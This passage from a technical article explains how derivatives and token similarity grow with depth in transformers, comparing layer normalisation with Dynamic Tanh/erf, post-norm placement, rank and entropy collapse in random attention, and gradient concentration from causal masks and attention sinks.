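Attention leaves the APJN unchanged because a change in one token moves the average over n tokens by only 1/n of its size, and the squared changes across all n tokens add up to a term of order 1/n. Attention still affects the derivatives indirectly by increasing q, which lowers the MLP's factor. But a change shared by all tokens does not average out. Alekseev's full recursion tracks this shared part with a second quantity, which matters when r is large.

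For example, a standard vision transformer with d = 768 and default initialisation has m = 0.189 and r = 0.094. If a block's input has q = 1 and p = 0.2, the attention layer raises these to 1.019 and 0.219. The MLP then raises them to 1.21 and 0.30 and multiplies the APJN by 1.19. The block therefore increases the cosine similarity between tokens, p/q, from 0.20 to 0.25.

### Power law or stretched exponential

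Some recent transformers replace layer normalisation with a function that acts on each entry separately. Dynamic Tanh (DyT) uses tanh(αh) and Dynamic erf (Derf) uses erf(αh), where α is trainable. The curves of these functions look similar to those of layer normalisation, but the derivatives grow differently with depth.

With layer normalisation, all the tokens slowly align, so p̃ tends to 1 and each block eventually adds m + r to q. After b blocks q is about b(m + r), and the block's factor is

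1 + m/q ≈ 1 + ζ/b, with ζ = m/(m + r)

The sum of ζ/b over the blocks is about ζ ln b, which gives growth like b^ζ. The exponent ζ is at most 1 for any weights. With the default initialisation, m is twice r, so ζ = ⅔.

With tanh or erf, q also grows in proportion to b, because the output of the function levels off near ±1. But the mean squared slope falls only like 1/√q. The entries of the token vectors spread over a range of width √q, and only those near zero, a share of order 1/√q, lie where the function is steep. Layer normalisation reduces the slope at every entry, while tanh and erf leave it large at the entries near zero. For Derf the mean squared slope approaches 2α/(π√q), and the block's factor is

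1 + k/√b, with k = 2αm/(π√(m + r p̃))

The sum of 1/√b over the blocks is about 2√b, so the APJN grows like e^(2k√b). The next term in the expansion of the logarithm multiplies this by b^(−k²/2). This growth is a stretched exponential, as in the erf networks with skip connections above.

With the default initialisation and α = 1, k is about 0.25. Increasing the depth from 128 to 512 blocks then multiplies the APJN by about 270 according to the large-depth formula, compared with 2.5 for layer normalisation. Doubling the standard deviation of every weight matrix in the MLP and attention layers multiplies m and r by 16, which leaves ζ unchanged but quadruples k.

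With layer normalisation, the squared length of the tokens grows like b but the APJN grows only like b^ζ, so the APJN shrinks relative to the squared length, like b^(−1/3) in the default case. Alekseev finds that one minus the cosine similarity between tokens falls at the same rate, so the tokens become harder to tell apart. With Derf, the cosine similarity instead settles below 1, at about 0.66 for these weights.

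The placement of the normalisation also matters. The networks above normalise the input to each branch, whereas the original transformer design, post-norm, normalises the sum of the skip connection and the branch. By the same calculation, a post-norm MLP layer leaves the mean squared derivative unchanged, but an attention layer multiplies it by 1/(1 + r p), because attention adds to the signal's variance and almost nothing to the derivatives. Once the tokens are aligned, 24 default blocks would shrink the mean squared derivative to about a ninth. This agrees with Doshi and colleagues' measurements in 24-block vision transformers, where post-norm networks were in the ordered phase at every weight variance they tried.

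### The test on a 128-block vision transformer

Alekseev compared the recursion with APJNs measured from each block to the last in vision transformers. The two agreed closely on artificial inputs that satisfy the symmetry assumption. Real images do not satisfy it, since their patches differ in length and similarity. For 120 images from CIFAR-100, Alekseev measured the average q and p at the first block and started the recursion from those values. In the middle and deep thirds of 128-block networks, the prediction was typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measurement.

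The theory fits better with depth because mixing makes the tokens' lengths, and their similarities to one another, more uniform. The fit was worst for the largest attention weights, even with the full recursion. With very small weights, the tokens keep their initial differences for longer, and the theory becomes accurate only in deeper blocks. In networks with layer normalisation, the theory also failed to predict the overall size of derivatives with respect to the input, a size that depends on the first few blocks. Alekseev started that comparison from block 8.

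The training tests compared layer normalisation with Derf on CIFAR-100, mostly over 10 to 20 epochs. Derf networks trained more slowly as depth increased and eventually failed to train, at a smaller depth when α was larger. Networks with layer normalisation learned at about the same rate at every depth tested. In 12-block networks, Alekseev enlarged the initial MLP and attention weights up to fourfold, except those that set the attention scores. Training became unstable for Derf with a large α but stayed stable for layer normalisation across the whole range. A lower learning rate or a longer warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually, helped Derf networks train.

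These results match the predicted trends, but each setting was run only once, so they can locate large instabilities but not detect small differences in accuracy. Gradient size also does not predict training speed. At 12 blocks, Derf with α ≈ 0.9 amplified gradients in the deeper blocks about as much as layer normalisation did, yet even α = 0.8 trained more slowly than layer normalisation. Setting α = 0.1 kept the gradients small and slowed training substantially.

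### When attention is not uniform

Uniform attention is a reasonable approximation only if the scores are small. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) drops this assumption and studies random attention in the limit of long sequences. Each score is the inner product of a query vector and a key vector, which the network computes from two tokens using random weights. The softmax exponentiates these roughly Gaussian scores, so a few unusually high ones can outweigh all the others.

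They write the standard deviation of the scores as β√(ln n), for tokens with q = 1, and find a sharp transition at

β_c = √(2/(1 − p))

Below β_c, attention is nearly uniform and produces the same output for every token, a failure called rank collapse. Above β_c, a few tokens receive a fixed share of the weight regardless of sequence length, a failure called entropy collapse that makes training unstable. The default vision transformer is far below the transition, since its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.31 and the critical value for 196 unrelated tokens is about 3.2. This supports Alekseev's third assumption at initialisation.

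Below β_c, a transformer trains only if its skip connections are strong enough to preserve the differences between tokens, and deeper transformers need stronger ones. Giorlandino and Goldt calculated the trainable region for a 60-layer BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words, and trained it from two initialisations in each regime. Those with rank or entropy collapse failed to train, as predicted. They also showed that the gradients for the query and key weights vanish below β_c. Alekseev's APJN does not capture this because it leaves out the derivatives of the attention scores.

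### Causal masks and learned attention

Language models usually apply a causal mask, which sets the attention weights on later tokens to zero. The mask does not depend on the input, so the softmax keeps its usual derivative, with zeros at the masked positions, as *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) notes. But the tokens are no longer interchangeable. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention acts on it like an ordinary layer, without the averaging that made its direct contribution negligible.

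The backward pass is just as uneven. The error that reaches a token through the averaged vectors is the sum of the errors at that token and all later ones, each multiplied by its attention weight on that token. With uniform causal attention over 2,048 tokens, the weights on the first token are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, which add up to 8.2. The weights on a token halfway through the sequence add up to 0.7. Gradients therefore tend to concentrate on early tokens even before training, and a theory with one q and one p cannot describe this difference between tokens.

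Training makes the imbalance much stronger. In many trained language models, a large share of the attention goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) measured gradients at the normalised inputs of attention layers, in models they trained and in published models with up to 9 billion parameters. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

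The Jacobian of normalisation, which slows the growth of derivatives at initialisation, also limits the effect of these sinks. It scales gradients roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the token vector, and trained models often have extremely large activations at the first token. Chen and colleagues argue that these activations develop because they weaken the concentrated gradients passed to earlier layers. To test this, they trained models with a modification that reduces those gradients directly. The attention sinks remained, but the large activations mostly disappeared.
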